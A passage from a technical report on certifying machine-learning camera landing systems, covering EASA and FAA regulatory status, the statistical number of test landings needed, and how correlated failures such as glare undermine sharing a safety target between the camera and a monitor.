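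The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its technical guidance to Level 3, and its announcement (EASA, 2026) set a 12 August deadline for comments.

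The FAA has published principles rather than detailed rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the industry has no method for assuring AI. The FAA favours using existing safety requirements wherever they are adequate and starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. The landing networks described so far are all of the first kind, so engineers can test the same version that flies.

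Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA gives no timetable for adopting AI, whereas EASA's roadmap sets out an expectation of fully autonomous airliners around 2050. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the FAA states that assuring machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Both agencies may eventually rely on a joint industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has worked on AI standards since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.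 Supporting material, including worked use cases, was due in June 2027.

A finished standard would specify what kinds of evidence applicants should collect, but it would not provide the missing error model. Applicants would still have to show how often a particular camera system fails.

### The gap in numbers

The table applies the $3/n$ rule used earlier for AutoLand's simulations, at 95% confidence, to the targets and to the evidence.

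| Evidence or target | Failure-free landings | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLand simulations inside its envelope | 30 | 9.5% |
| Typical flight tests for conventional automatic landing | 100 | 3% |
| Needed for the worst-case touchdown limit | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Needed for the average touchdown limit | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Needed for a rate of one in a billion | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

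Simulating 3 million landings is feasible. At 230 seconds each, they would take about 22 years in real time on one computer, or eight days on a thousand. Flying 3 million approaches is not feasible, since it would take 450,000 flight hours at the rate Daedalean once collected data, 40 approaches in six hours. Three billion landings would equal about 75 years of the world's commercial flights, which Valentin and colleagues put at roughly 40 million a year.

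The comparison is slightly unfair to AutoLand, because leaving its requirement region leads to a missed approach rather than a bad landing. Regulators tolerate missed approaches far more readily. The FAA allows up to 5% of approaches to be abandoned below 500 feet, and AutoLand's whole approach is below 400 feet. Supporting a 5% limit takes only 59 landings without a failure, about twice as many as the Illinois team simulated. But this limit applies only if the aircraft detects that it has left the region, and an aircraft that depends on a faulty camera may not detect this.

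The 90% conformance that Li and colleagues aimed for is even harder to compare with the targets, because it counts images rather than landings. Suppose engineers wanted the safety proof to cover all but one in a million landings of 1,000 images each. If they relied only on the average miss rate per image, that rate could be at most one in a billion to guarantee this coverage, whereas 90% conformance allows one miss in ten images. Landings can be safe without meeting this limit, as AutoLand's were despite their misses, but the proof did not cover those landings.

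Other methods of proof also need data. A conformal bound that fails only once in a million landings would need at least 999,999 held-out landings. To use a geometric proof for the average touchdown limit, engineers would have to show that images break the proof's conditions in no more than about one landing in a million.

### Sharing the target with a monitor

The camera doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. A bad landing requires both a serious perception fault and a failure to catch it, so

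$$P(\text{bad landing}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{fault}).$$

If the camera has a serious fault in one landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses one fault in 1,000, the result is one bad landing in a million. (A real system would also need to reserve some of the target for large errors caused by ordinary noise. Thys and colleagues reserve a fifth.)

This appears to cut the number of tests needed from 3 million to about 6,000. About 3,000 landings without a fault would support the camera's figure, and 3,000 faults caught without a miss would support the monitor's. The combined confidence would be only 90%, but about 3,700 tests of each part would restore it to 95%.

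The saving depends on the independence assumption that the monitor catches the camera's real faults as reliably as it catches the faults in the test. Glare could break this assumption by affecting both the camera and the monitor. For example, each might have an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 but fail much more often in glare.

| Light | Share of landings | Camera has a fault | Monitor would miss it | Both |
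|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Other light | 99% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.000025% |
| All landings | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |

Multiplying the camera's average fault rate by the monitor's average miss rate gives one bad landing in a million, but the true rate is about one in 40,000, or 25 times the target. Half of the camera's faults occur in glare, where the monitor performs worst, so the monitor misses about 2.5% of real faults rather than 0.1%.

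Testing the monitor on the camera's real faults, in the proportions in which they occur, would reveal the problem. But a camera with one fault in 1,000 landings takes about 3 million landings to produce 3,000 faults, so this approach no longer reduces the number of landings needed. Engineers can instead create faults artificially or search for them in simulation, but then they need other evidence that the test faults represent the real ones.

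A monitor that uses different sensors is more likely to fail independently of the camera. Glare doesn't affect a radar altimeter or an inertial sensor, and even an imprecise satellite position could show that the camera has found a runway 200 m from the right one. But the camera and its monitor may still share some causes of failure. If both use the same runway database, a wrong entry can cause errors in both. Jamming may also block satellite signals just when the aircraft is relying on its camera.

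Thys and colleagues split the target for losing guidance in a similar way. They allow satellite guidance to fail in one approach in 1,000 and the camera to be unavailable in 8% of approaches (5% because of weather and 3% because of false alarms). If the causes are independent, the aircraft loses both in 8 approaches per 100,000. The requirement for satellite guidance is therefore 12.5 times looser than it would be without the camera. But one failure in 1,000 would be far too optimistic in an area with regular jamming, and jamming can coincide with low cloud, as it did at Vardø.

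A pilot can also reduce the risk, but protects much more against lost guidance than against wrong guidance. Thys and colleagues assume that a pilot reduces the risk from wrong guidance by a factor of seven. On that assumption, adding a pilot to the camera and monitor in the glare example would reduce the rate of bad landings from one in 40,000 to about one in 280,000, which is still several times the target rate.

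Regulators accept less statistical evidence for some systems in which the pilot steers. One example is landing guidance on a head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view. EASA accepts 80 simulated approaches in limiting winds as evidence that this guidance is robust, if no more than 20% end in a missed approach. This option applies only where wind is the most critical factor, which would be hard to show for a camera-based system because lighting also affects its performance.
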